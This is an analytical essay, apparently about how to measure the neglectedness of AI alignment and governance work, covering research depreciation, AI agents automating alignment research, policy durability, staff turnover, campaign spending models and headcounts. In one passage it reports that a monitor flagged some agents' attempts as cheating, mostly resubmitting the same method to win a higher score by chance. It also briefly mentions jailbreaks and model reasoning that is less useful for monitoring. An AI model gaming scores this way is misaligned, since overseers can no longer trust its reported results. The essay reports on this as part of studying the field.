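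Later reorganisations are harder to interpret, because if people go on doing the same work under a new manager, neither the stock nor the flow has changed. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved all seven members to other teams in early 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had also dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could pose catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denied it.

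### Research that is still in use

The best argument for a low depreciation rate is that researchers still use old ideas. One example is learning from human preferences, in which people judge an AI system's behaviour and developers train the system towards what people prefer. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a forum post from 2020, lists two early versions. In TAMER (2009), a person trains an agent by giving it feedback as it acts. In active reward learning (2014), a robot asks for ratings when they would be most informative.

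By 2023 companies were using the approach in commercial AI. Chen and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 2-Chat on more than 1.4 million human comparisons. That year Rafailov and colleagues published direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without first building a separate model to score them. Chen and colleagues later had AI agents look for ways to stop a small language model from taking harmful actions to gain power. Of the methods the agents proposed, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. The agents also proposed methods to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, and 98% of these built on another method from 2023.

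The idea of training on human judgements has outlasted particular ways of doing it. Developers who switched to DPO still relied on that idea, although they no longer needed their software for building scoring models.

This history can't establish a depreciation rate, because a line of research chosen for having survived is weak evidence about the average project. Three years is also a short test, since 61% of a method's value would remain even at the national accountants' traditional rate of 15% a year. Chen and colleagues attribute the agents' choices to the dominant literature on each failure, so the choices may partly reflect which papers are best known.

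Chen and colleagues also have some direct evidence on how much earlier work helps. Their agents normally started with a survey of published methods. With the survey, they closed 29.4% of the gap between the original model's score on sycophancy and a perfect score, compared with 20.7% without it. Each figure comes from a single run. The difference may also understate how much the literature helps, because the agents' underlying model had probably learned about many of the papers during training. Still, the result suggests that published alignment research makes new work more productive as well as using up easy discoveries.

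### Research that has lost value

Some early theoretical work studied designs that nobody has built. AIXI (2000) is a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent that no real computer could run. A Gödel machine (2003) would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove the change was an improvement. Today's leading systems are large neural networks trained on data, and results about agents that prove theorems about their own code don't directly apply to them.

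The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a nonprofit known for theoretical work on ideal agents, but *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* reports that about half of the institute's research since 2016 had been on machine learning, apparently as a hedge in case AGI came from scaling up existing methods. Writing off all the theory would be premature, since some of its concepts may apply to any capable agent.

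Methods for existing systems can also stop working as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the company's newest model, is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Researchers proposed consistency training in 2025 as a remedy for sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), but a 2026 paper that Chen and colleagues cite reports that it can reinforce a model's existing misaligned tendencies. Benchmarks also need revising for each model, because the old tasks are easy for more capable models.

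On the other hand, the best methods in Chen and colleagues' study still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used. This is some evidence that the methods are durable, though the range of sizes is small and nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

An estimator can exclude spending on methods that fail on newer models from the effective stock, since researchers have to solve those problems again. Spending on theory that applies only to designs nobody built can also be excluded, because it left the easy discoveries about real systems still to be made. If a quarter of the field's $600 million had gone to such work, the effective stock would be $450 million and the field would look a third more neglected. Spending on preference learning should stay in the count because developers still use the results. Removing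 obsolete projects one by one takes more effort than applying the same yearly depreciation rate to everything, but it suits a field where some ideas last for decades and others fail with the next model.

### Ord on early and late work

In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Ord wrote that people know less about a distant threat than about a near one, which is a reason to expect much early research to be wasted. Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer may learn that a different risk was more important, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord called this nearsightedness. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

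Some other work is more valuable when done early. A better choice of direction benefits everything that follows, and people who acquire skills or influence sooner have longer to use them. Recruiting can compound, and Ord thought an early hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work, although rapid growth might also change the movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. He thought labour used early for growth or for choosing a direction could be ten times as valuable.

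Ord was less certain about serial depth, meaning research with many stages that people have to complete in order. Serial depth is a reason to start early, but the business examples he knew of covered only a couple of years. Early research can also help indirectly, by showing which parts of a risk are serious or by making the subject respectable enough to attract academics. Ord later added Cotton-Barratt's argument about hedging against an early deadline as another reason for direct research.

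Ord's tenfold figures are rough judgements about what to do next, so they shouldn't be used to weight past spending. An estimator can now see which early results people used, and has no reason to discount a 2009 paper on human feedback by nine-tenths merely because it was early. Multiplying past recruitment spending by ten would count much of the recruits' work twice. Suppose $1 million of recruiting brought in researchers who have since earned $10 million. The stock already includes those salaries, so the recruiting shouldn't also be valued at $10 million.

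The balance between early and late work has also changed since Ord's essay. When he wrote it, experts in surveys expected human-level AI in 25 to 35 years, and he expected the best career advice to shift over the decades from building a movement to specialist technical work. If AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029, as Hassabis expects, the benefits of recruiting have little time to compound, and researchers gain less by waiting to learn more about the problem.

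### When research becomes cheap

If AI systems can do alignment research cheaply, past spending is a poor guide to what the existing stock of research would cost to rebuild. Chen and colleagues tested whether AI systems can do this research on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small, openly available model. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and built on one another's results. A separate program scored the trained models on three to five benchmarks and disqualified any that became significantly worse at general tasks. The rules forbade the agents from copying answers from a stronger model.

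The agents reduced all ten failures. In every case, their top-ranked method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had no chance to test and revise their ideas. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which biases it upwards, and researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

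An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $130, less than a researcher received for one hour. The agents' cost excludes the chips for training and the work of building the tests.

In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had already received some alignment training. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

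If people or agents could redo a share a of past work at a fraction c of its original cost, rebuilding the stock would cost

z × (1 − a + ac)

The table applies this to the $600 million field. The last column uses the ratio of $4 to $150, which compares hourly costs but not how much each hour achieves.

| Share of past work that agents could redo | Cost to rebuild at a tenth of the original price | Cost to rebuild at 2.7% of the original price |
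|---|---|---|
| 25% | $465 million | $454 million |
| 50% | $330 million | $308 million |
| 90% | $114 million | $74 million |

The share of the work that agents can redo matters more than how cheaply they do it, because the remaining human work soon makes up most of the cost. Chen and colleagues' results cover only failures that existing tests can measure. New or rare failures have no benchmark, and some may appear only when a model works on a task for days, which makes each experiment slow. Research that is hard for people to check is riskier to automate, because mistakes or cheating could go unnoticed. Even in their study, a monitor flagged 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 attempts as cheating. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

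The experiment is weaker evidence about whether trained researchers are losing value. The agents did no better in 30 further runs that started from a human idea than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. But in both sets of runs they had access to the same literature, most of it by human researchers.

When new work costs less than old work did, the cost of rebuilding the stock is a better divisor than the original spending. Suppose all alignment research suddenly costs a tenth of what it used to. A $6 million gift then buys as much work as $60 million did before. It adds 10% to a stock that originally cost $600 million, because that stock would now cost only $60 million to rebuild.

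But other people's money also buys more. If that field grows by 20% a year and faces a deadline in five years, others will spend another $893 million, bringing the total by the deadline to $1.49 billion at the old prices. At the new prices, each dollar spent from now on buys what $10 did before, so the total is equivalent to $9.5 billion at the old prices. A dollar given today also adds the equivalent of $10, so the divisor is about $950 million. The gift is roughly 1.6 times as effective as it would have been without automation, whereas dividing by the stock alone would give a factor of ten.

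A later drop in the price of research reduces the value of giving now. If research becomes ten times cheaper only after two more years, the total by the deadline is equivalent to $7.2 billion at today's prices, and a dollar spent today adds one dollar to it. That dollar is then about a fifth as effective as it would be without automation. A donor who expects this could delay funding work that agents will soon be able to do, and pay now for the benchmarks those agents will need. These projections assume that a field can make good use of a sudden increase in research before the deadline.

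### Whether general machine learning research counts

Most estimates of the alignment field include only people who work on the problem deliberately. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that this leaves out useful work by academics in neighbouring areas, such as making AI systems more robust or easier to inspect. Its author put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000 and estimated the relevant share as

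(C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and S is the share that aims at short-term safety. CS is the part of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety, and SL is the part of short-term safety research that helps align very advanced AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 90,000 researchers, with C at 90%, S at 5%, CS at 5% and SL at 10%. The relevant share is then 0.95%, or 855 people. The post treats their work as 80% less effective than deliberate alignment research, so they are equivalent to 171 alignment researchers. If SL is 1%, the number of people falls to 86, equivalent to only 17 alignment researchers. For comparison, a review cited in the post found about 110 AI researchers who had published on safety in 2019, most of them in or close to the deliberate field. The author concluded that the academic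 contribution was at least of the same order as the deliberate one, but had low confidence in the particular estimates.

A commenter named Buck replied that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else won't help much with its core problems. He estimated that deliberate work made up about 70% of the total by value. He pointed out that the post lists nine academic contributions over two decades, but calls two results from a single year of the deliberate field more significant than any of them. The author replied that the nine were just examples he had happened across.

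These positions are closer than they sound. Including work outside the deliberate field multiplies the divisor by 1.4 if deliberate work makes up 70% of the total, and by 2 if academics contribute as much as the deliberate field does. The difference is larger on a cumulative count if academic work is older and has grown more slowly than the deliberate field. The table assumes that the deliberate field spends $100 million this year and has grown by 20% a year, while relevant academic work has grown by 10% a year.

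| Position | Spending this year | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Count deliberate work only | $100 million | $600 million |
| Deliberate work is 70% of this year's total | $143 million | $1,071 million |
| Deliberate work is half of this year's total | $200 million | $1,700 million |

Alignment looks half as neglected in the last row as in the first when measured by annual spending, and about a third as neglected when measured by cumulative spending.

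Counting every dollar of machine learning research at full value would be a mistake. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which uses publication data through 2023, found that safety research was growing fast but still a very small part of AI research. A stock that included all AI research would therefore consist almost entirely of non-safety work, and would hardly change if alignment spending doubled.

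Another commenter suggested separating work that improves the wider field from work on the problem itself, a distinction that helps in choosing a divisor. General research that gives alignment researchers better tools makes their work more productive without using up the easy discoveries, so it should affect the tractability estimate rather than the stock. Research that answers an alignment question belongs in the stock, whatever its purpose.

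An estimator who includes academic work for AI also has to include it for the fields AI is compared with. Another reply to the post noted that it would be odd to say animal welfare isn't neglected because many academics study animals. Spillovers change AI safety's relative position only if they are proportionally larger or smaller than those in other fields.

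## What accumulates and decays in AI governance

AI governance work leaves behind laws, institutions with budgets, political capital and trained staff. Laws usually last for decades, while a contact in a legislature may change jobs within a year. A new government can also undo years of work in a day, as has happened with AI, which is why sceptics say that little of this work lasts. Because these resources last for such different lengths of time, a single depreciation rate would be wrong for most of what the field has built.

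### Laws and promises

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A president can issue or revoke such an order with a signature. Companies can withdraw their promises just as easily. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

Legislatures also revise or delay statutes. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 with a law based on notices. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. In July 2026 the EU postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028. If AGI arrives in 2028, as Hassabis thinks it might, those duties will have had little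 time to work.

Other laws have survived or grown stronger. In August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though CCIA, a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025.

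Close referendums, unlike a handful of well-known cases, can show the rate at which policies are lost. US states have held hundreds of votes since 1900 in which a policy passed or failed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Chance largely decides such votes, so the winning and losing policies should be similar in other ways. A hundred years later, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force. Just under 40% of those that narrowly failed were also in force, because supporters had got them enacted later.

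These figures imply two depreciation rates. Winning policies disappeared at about 0.2% a year. The advantage of having won shrank from 100 percentage points to about 40, or about 0.9% a year on average, mostly because losing policies passed later. It shrank faster in the first few decades. A donor should use the second rate, since a campaign achieves less if the law would have passed anyway.

Estimates of the value of policy campaigns often assume that a win is worth about five extra years of the policy. The referendum data suggest closer to 100 years. The five-year figure may partly allow for other losses, such as a policy that stays in force but stops having much effect. That could justify some reduction, but probably not a twentyfold one.

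AI laws may be less durable than the average policy put to a referendum. Such policies most likely persist because people stop paying attention to them after the vote, and those that drew more news coverage beforehand persisted somewhat less. The public is unlikely to stop paying attention to AI soon. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, two-thirds of voters in the November 2026 elections said AI would do society more harm than good.

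A law can also stay in force while technology makes it irrelevant. Utah's proposed AI Transparency Act and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, both apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If dangerous models can later be trained with less computation, laws with this threshold will miss some of them.

Even so, most statutes stay in force, contrary to the claim that governance work doesn't last. Executive orders may last too, since presidents repeal them less often than states repeal referendum policies. But an order's survival doesn't show how much it achieves, because a later president might have issued a similar one anyway.

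### Institutions

An institution accumulates a budget, legal powers, procedures and expertise. A legislature can abolish it or cut its funding, and the government can change its purpose. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its remit toward American competitiveness and national security. This change does not reduce the total of the institute's past budgets, but it partly reduces the resources that still serve safety. The reduction is only partial because staff who can test a model for dangerous abilities are still useful for safety.

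Legal powers also lose value if nobody uses them. Segerie (2026) warns in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that the EU's AI Act may lead to no meaningful penalties even where companies plainly fail to comply. Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that lobbies on AI risk. He compares the AI Act with the EU's Digital Services Act for online platforms, which he says has had very little strong enforcement. If he is right, the money advocates spent winning the enforcement powers still counts towards the stock, but its value depends on how much pressure they apply each year.

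New institutions can also meet resistance from existing ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes proposals for a special AI committee in the next US Congress. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions.

### Political capital

Advocates build political capital by meeting officials, giving reliable advice and helping them with their own goals. Much of it depends on a relationship with one official and is lost when that official leaves the job.

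The Congressional Research Service's *Staff Tenure in Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2006-2016* (2016) used pay records to measure how long staff had been in their posts. If the number of posts is steady, the share of staff who have been in post for less than a year is roughly the share of posts that change hands each year. The last column of the table shows how many people would have been in post for five years or more if posts always changed hands at that rate.

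| Post in a House office | Median years in post | Less than one year | Five years or more | Five years or more at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative assistant | 1.2 | 41% | 5% | 7% |
| Legislative director | 1.7 | 34% | 12% | 13% |
| Chief of staff | 2.8 | 22% | 30% | 30% |

The last two columns are close, so a constant yearly depreciation rate describes these relationships quite well. The rate is about 41% for contacts with legislative assistants and 22% for contacts with chiefs of staff. An advocate who met a hundred assistants three years ago would find about twenty of them still in the same job.

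More recent figures also show high turnover. LegiStorm's *Congress and State Legislatures 2025 in Review* (2026) gives a turnover index of 0.72 for House offices and 0.29 for Senate offices. LegiStorm's *About Turnover* defines the index as the annual salaries of the staff who left divided by the salaries the office actually paid that year. Incomplete pay records inflate the index, and LegiStorm did not yet have all the House's records for the last quarter of 2025. If a full quarter's pay was missing, the House figure should be nearer 0.54.

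Turnover is also high at the top of government. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump White House sees high turnover rate in second term*, 66% of senior White House staff left during the first two years of Trump's first term, or about 42% a year.

These rates overstate the loss of political capital, because people who leave a job often stay in politics. The Congressional Research Service counts a promoted assistant as new to the position, and LegiStorm counts someone who moves to another member's office as a departure. LegiStorm attributes much of the Republican turnover in 2025 to staff who joined the new administration. An advocate who knew one of them may have gained a more useful contact.

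Elections can change the value of political capital just as suddenly. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House. Contacts with Democrats on congressional committees immediately became more valuable, without any further spending.

Money doesn't reliably buy this kind of influence. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors, spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. NDTV Profit reports that he then supported state AI rules that the fund's donors opposed.

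### Trained staff

Policy skills last longer than contacts because people take them from job to job. But government has trouble keeping people who have these skills. Furnas and LaPira found in *Congressional Capacity Brief* that most congressional staff who managed a policy area had only one or two years' experience in Congress. So advocates have to explain the basics of AI repeatedly, even to offices they have worked with before.

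Better pay may slow the loss of congressional staff. Hetrick (2023), in *Despite improvement, last year's staff turnover was still among the House's worst*, reports that House turnover rose by 55% in 2021. The House then raised office budgets by 21% and introduced a minimum salary of $45,000, and retention improved by 8%. The pandemic and the attack on the Capitol contributed to the departures, so some of this improvement might have happened without the extra money.

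Staff who leave may also take their knowledge of AI rules to companies that oppose those rules. LegiStorm counted 755 former congressional employees who registered as lobbyists in 2025, over 45% more than in 2024. A move to a company that opposes AI rules hardly changes the total stock of expertise, but it reduces the stock available to safety advocates.

Training can also have effects that last for years. Segerie founded ML4Good, which runs short courses in AI safety, and says that about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni now work in the field, including at the EU's AI Office. Some would probably have entered the field anyway. Legislators can also take their expertise to more powerful positions. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote major AI laws in Colorado and California, won seats in the US House in November 2026, so Rutinel's expertise has outlasted the Colorado act.

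### Combining the four stocks

An estimator who wants one figure for AI governance should depreciate each stock separately and add the results. Suppose the field's spending has grown by 20% a year to reach $100 million, with half always going to passing laws and half to building relationships with legislative assistants. If the laws depreciate by 0.9% a year and the relationships by 41%, the effective stock is $385 million out of $600 million spent. Applying the average of the two rates to all the spending would give only $293 million, because it would depreciate the laws far too quickly.

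### Defending a law

Passing a law is close to a one-off problem, because all the earlier effort contributes and advocates don't have to repeat it. But enforcing the law costs money every year, as does defending it, since opponents can keep trying to repeal or override it.

US state AI laws show how frequent these attempts can be. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House proposed a single national standard in March 2026. That July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state ones. The same month, two House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI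 developers. A separate House draft, the Great American AI Act, proposed a three-year freeze on state AI laws.

None of this had become a federal statute by December 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Congress still had no comprehensive AI law that month. By then, one sponsor of the FRONTIER Act had proposed letting stronger state laws stand. But defenders of state laws had to respond each time. EPIC published objections to the executive order, the White House proposal and the commission's statement, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

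Federal pressure can also keep a state bill from passing. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Utah's AI Transparency Act failed in the state senate after the White House wrote to oppose it. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill, then unseated a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the primary vote. He plans to bring the bill back, and his work on the first version should reduce the effort the second one takes.

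The value of defence depends on how much it lengthens a law's life. Suppose advocates spend $30 million to win a law, and opponents then have a 15% chance of overturning it each year. The law lasts 6.7 years on average, so each year it is in force costs $4.5 million. If advocates spend another $2 million a year on defence and this cuts the chance to 5%, the law lasts 20 years on average and each year costs $3.5 million. Both probabilities are far above the loss rate in the referendum data, but a law with wealthy and determined opponents might face risks that high.

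A donor considering the defence fund should compare a gift with the $2 million that others spend on defence each year. The earlier $30 million got the law passed, but it doesn't fund this year's legal defence.

### Why contests favour annual spending

In the formulas for research, other people's money brings the solution closer. In politics, some of that money pays for work against it. Economists often model such a contest by assuming that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the spending. If your side spends a and your opponents spend b, your chance is

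a / (a + b)

and an extra dollar adds

b / (a + b)²

If your side spends $20 million and your opponents spend $100 million, you have a 17% chance of winning, and an extra $1 million adds about 0.7 percentage points.

Both a and b are amounts spent on the current contest, so a flow is the natural measure. An advertisement from an earlier election doesn't run again in this one. Suppose each side's spending had stayed the same over five elections. An estimator who put the running totals of $100 million and $500 million into the formula would conclude that $1 million adds only 0.14 points, a fifth of the right answer.

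Some effects of a campaign outlast the election, since voters may remember a candidate's name and the winner may remember who helped. But if the effect of campaign advertising fades by 60% a year, the rate some economists have assumed for brand advertising, only 16% of it is left by the next congressional election two years later.

The formula also shows why your own side's budget is a poor measure of neglectedness in a contest. Cutting that budget from $20 million to $10 million would make your side look twice as neglected, but would raise the gain from an extra $1 million by only about 20%, from 0.69 points to 0.83. When your side spends much less than its opponents, the value of an extra dollar is close to 1/b, where b is the opponents' spending.

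### Spending in the 2026 midterms

At the start of 2026, the two sides of the AI debate looked about as unequal as in that example. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported in February that Leading the Future planned to spend up to $125 million on candidates who favoured a single national approach to AI regulation. Anthropic had just pledged $20 million to Public First, a fund for candidates who wanted stricter oversight.

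By November the side that wanted stricter rules had spent slightly more. Public First says it spent over $63 million, while NDTV Profit puts Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more. CNBC's count of election filings up to 20 October gives lower figures, about $39 million from groups that favoured stronger safeguards and $34 million from Leading the Future's network, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. These add up to $73 million, but the same report gives a total of about $78.5 million without explaining the difference.

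| Figures used | For stricter rules | For lighter rules | Added by an extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans and pledges, February | $20 million | $125 million | 0.59 points |
| Filings to 20 October | $39 million | $34 million | 0.64 points |
| Reported after the election | $63 million | $54 million | 0.39 points |

Only the last two rows count money the groups had spent. Leading the Future announced commitments of $140 million, and its donor Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later backed out of a planned $25 million gift. A donor who relied on the February plans would have misjudged which side was short of money.

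The table also assumes that the other side doesn't react. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, mobilised safety advocates. If every extra dollar leads opponents to add one of their own, its effect is (b − a)/(a + b)². If your side has $20 million and the other has $100 million, an extra $1 million still adds 0.56 points to your side's chance. If your side has $63 million and the other has $54 million, it lowers that chance by 0.07 points, because matched spending brings the two sides closer to equal.

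Bores's own race shows the limits of a model that treats each side's money as equally effective and leaves out what voters thought before either side spent anything. An Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million to support him, and Leading the Future's network spent $8.3 million against him. His side had 64% of that money, but he lost the Democratic primary by 39% to 35%. One defeat can't refute a probability, though, and his side might have started well behind.

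Overall win rates are no better as a test. NDTV Profit reports that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First won, compared with at least 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won without its help.

Winning seats also doesn't guarantee a law. A federal law has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, and most need 60 votes in the Senate, so blocking a law is easier than passing one. If a dollar spent on blocking counts for two spent on passing, advocates with $63 million have a 37% chance against opponents with $54 million, compared with 54% if the dollars counted equally. In the fight over state AI laws, these hurdles help the advocates, because their opponents need a federal statute.

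### Whether lobbying has diminishing returns

People who use the neglectedness framework disagree about whether it applies to lobbying at all. Some argue that research on lobbying and campaign finance suggests diminishing returns, as in science.

The other side replies that the cited studies didn't test whether returns diminish. One found that lobbying works better on issues that get little public attention, but this comparison between issues doesn't show whether the second million dollars spent on the same issue achieves less than the first. The campaign studies found no causal effect of advertising in general elections but some effect in primaries and local races, which is also little evidence about the effect of successive dollars. Voting may even produce increasing returns. If a bill needs 51 votes and has 40, the next ten achieve nothing by themselves, the eleventh passes it, and any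 further votes add nothing.

The reply is right about the studies, but the voting example is too simple. Advocates rarely know exactly how many votes they have, so each extra vote raises the chance of passing, and raises it most when the vote is likely to be close. Returns therefore probably increase for a side that is far behind and diminish once it has caught up.

The contest formula above can't show this, because its returns diminish from the first dollar. A version that squares both amounts can:

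a² / (a² + b²)

| Your side's spending, against $100 million | Added by $1 million, simple formula | Added by $1 million, squared formula |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 0.69 points | 0.37 points |
| $50 million | 0.44 points | 0.64 points |
| $100 million | 0.25 points | 0.50 points |

In the squared version, a donor does more good by giving to a side that already has $50 million than to one that has $20 million. Neither formula comes from data on AI lobbying. The choice between them matters most for a very small side, where an ordinary neglectedness estimate would most favor giving.

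### Political will and repetition

Segerie argues that funders misjudge how crowded advocacy is because they treat repetition as redundancy. The second team to make a discovery adds little to research, but officials often act only after hearing the same concern from several independent people. Segerie says senior colleagues have often told him an institution was "already covered" when there had been only one talk, in 2023.

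Staff turnover strengthens this argument. Suppose a legislative assistant has to hear about a risk three times before taking it seriously, and 41% of assistants leave their posts each year. If advocates visit once a year, only 35% of assistants stay long enough for the third conversation. If they visit every three months, 77% do. Advocates who visit every three months also convince about 60% more assistants per conversation, because they spend fewer conversations on assistants who leave before the third. In this example, each visit becomes more valuable as visits become more frequent, up to the point where everyone has heard enough.

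The number of conversations needed is uncertain. Segerie cites a study in which long doorstep conversations moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and infers that a single half-hour meeting with a busy official achieves almost nothing. But the study concerned voters, and officials may respond differently to expert advice.

His point about repetition is part of a larger claim that political will, not research, is now the bottleneck in AI safety. He says that companies haven't adopted safety practices that already exist, and cites a rating by the nonprofit SaferAI in which the best company scored 35%, while a company that adopted every good practice already used in the industry would score 59%. He believes that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Yet US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers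 for every advocate, and he thinks there should be at least as many advocates as researchers.

Segerie acknowledges that his think tank would benefit if funders agreed with him, and his estimate of what policymakers have heard comes largely from his own meetings. Some of his other figures have needed correction. He reported that only one of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI mentioned "takeover". A reader who used an AI model to search for the idea instead of the word found that 108 (7%) raised loss of control or similar concerns. Segerie replied that only about nine described a threat to humanity's existence. He had also cited researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a strong international agreement would cut the risk of AI takeover from 45% to 7%. Greenblatt has since raised the second figure to about 19%, which is still a large reduction.

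A more basic objection is that existing practices may not be enough. If nobody knows how to make very advanced AI safe, officials who are willing to act will have little to require. Segerie replies that measures such as incident reporting would at least show whether current methods are failing. That is a good reason to adopt them, but not evidence that additional advocacy is worth more than additional research, because researchers would still have to solve the problems those reports revealed.

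Other critics accept the need for political will but doubt that private meetings create it. A former corporate lobbyist argued that US politicians follow money and votes, so changing their beliefs does little unless the public or donors want the same thing. Segerie answered that most Americans had supported AI regulation for some time without getting it, and that laws in California and New York came about more because individual legislators cared. The November elections give the critics some support. NDTV Profit quotes a former adviser to President Biden who expects members of Congress to fear angry voters more than pro-AI spending. But it will take at least one session of the new Congress to see whether that fear leads to a law.

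Some people would rather wait for a serious accident to create political will, as happened in aviation and nuclear power. Segerie thinks an accident leads to good rules only if officials already understand what it means and have a proposal ready. On this view, it is worth building relationships with officials before an accident, although turnover in Congress means advocates have to keep renewing them until one happens. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, fears that early regulation would lock in the wrong approach. This is a serious concern because a bad law could last as long as a good one.

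Segerie's case for advocates would be stronger if AI made research easier to produce. He expects AI to speed up policy analysis but not the work of reaching agreement between people. If he is right, replacing old policy papers will take less work, but replacing a lost relationship with a minister will still take about as many meetings.

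## Technical and governance work counted each way

The 2025 count of 1,100 people that 80,000 Hours cites comes from two lists of organisations. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that about 600 FTEs did technical AI safety work and about 500 did non-technical work, such as policy, governance and advocacy. His earlier post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), gave about 300 for technical work and 100 for non-technical work.

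McAleese found organisations with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many people at each worked on safety. His technical list has 67 active organisations with 604 FTEs. The largest organisations on the technical and non-technical lists are the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, respectively, with 50 FTEs each.

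### One example, four counts

Between 2022 and 2025 the technical field doubled, or grew 26% a year, and the non-technical field grew fivefold, or 71% a year. The table below assumes that both fields have always grown at these rates and will continue to until 2028. It treats all non-technical work as governance. The table is only an illustration, since nobody counted the staff in most of these years.

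| Count | Technical | Governance | Technical ÷ governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual flow, 2025 | 600 | 500 | 1.2 |
| Stock to the end of 2025 | 2,900 person-years | 1,200 person-years | 2.4 |
| Effective stock, with 15% and 40% depreciation | 1,840 person-years | 770 person-years | 2.4 |
| Total to a deadline at the end of 2028 (projected) | 5,800 person-years | 6,000 person-years | 0.97 |

A ratio above 1 means governance is more neglected than technical work. The difference is small when measured by annual flow, because one more person adds 0.17% to the technical field and 0.2% to governance.

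That ratio doubles when measured by stock because governance work has grown faster than technical research, so a smaller share of it was done in earlier years. The governance stock equals 2.4 years of work at the 2025 level, compared with 4.8 years for technical research. About 40% of all governance work to date would have taken place in 2025.

Depreciation hardly changes the comparison between technical and governance work, because each field loses about 36% of its stock. The assumed rate for technical work is 15% a year, the rate national accountants have traditionally used for research. The assumed rate for governance work is 40% a year, which is close to the turnover of legislative assistants. Governance work depreciates faster, but it is more recent and has had less time to depreciate.

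The last row, which assumes that growth continues, reverses the order: technical research looks more neglected, though only by 3%. There would be 1,200 technical and 2,500 governance staff in 2028, and four-fifths of the governance total would be work done after 2025.

### Which assumption moves the ranking

The two totals cross almost exactly at the three-year deadline, so a small change to the deadline or to the projected growth of governance work can change which field is ahead.

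| Change to the example | Technical | Governance | Technical ÷ governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline at the end of 2027 | 4,600 | 3,500 | 1.3 |
| Deadline at the end of 2030 | 9,200 | 17,600 | 0.5 |
| Governance grows by 30% a year after 2025 | 5,800 | 3,800 | 1.5 |
| Governance stays at 500 people after 2025 | 5,800 | 2,700 | 2.2 |

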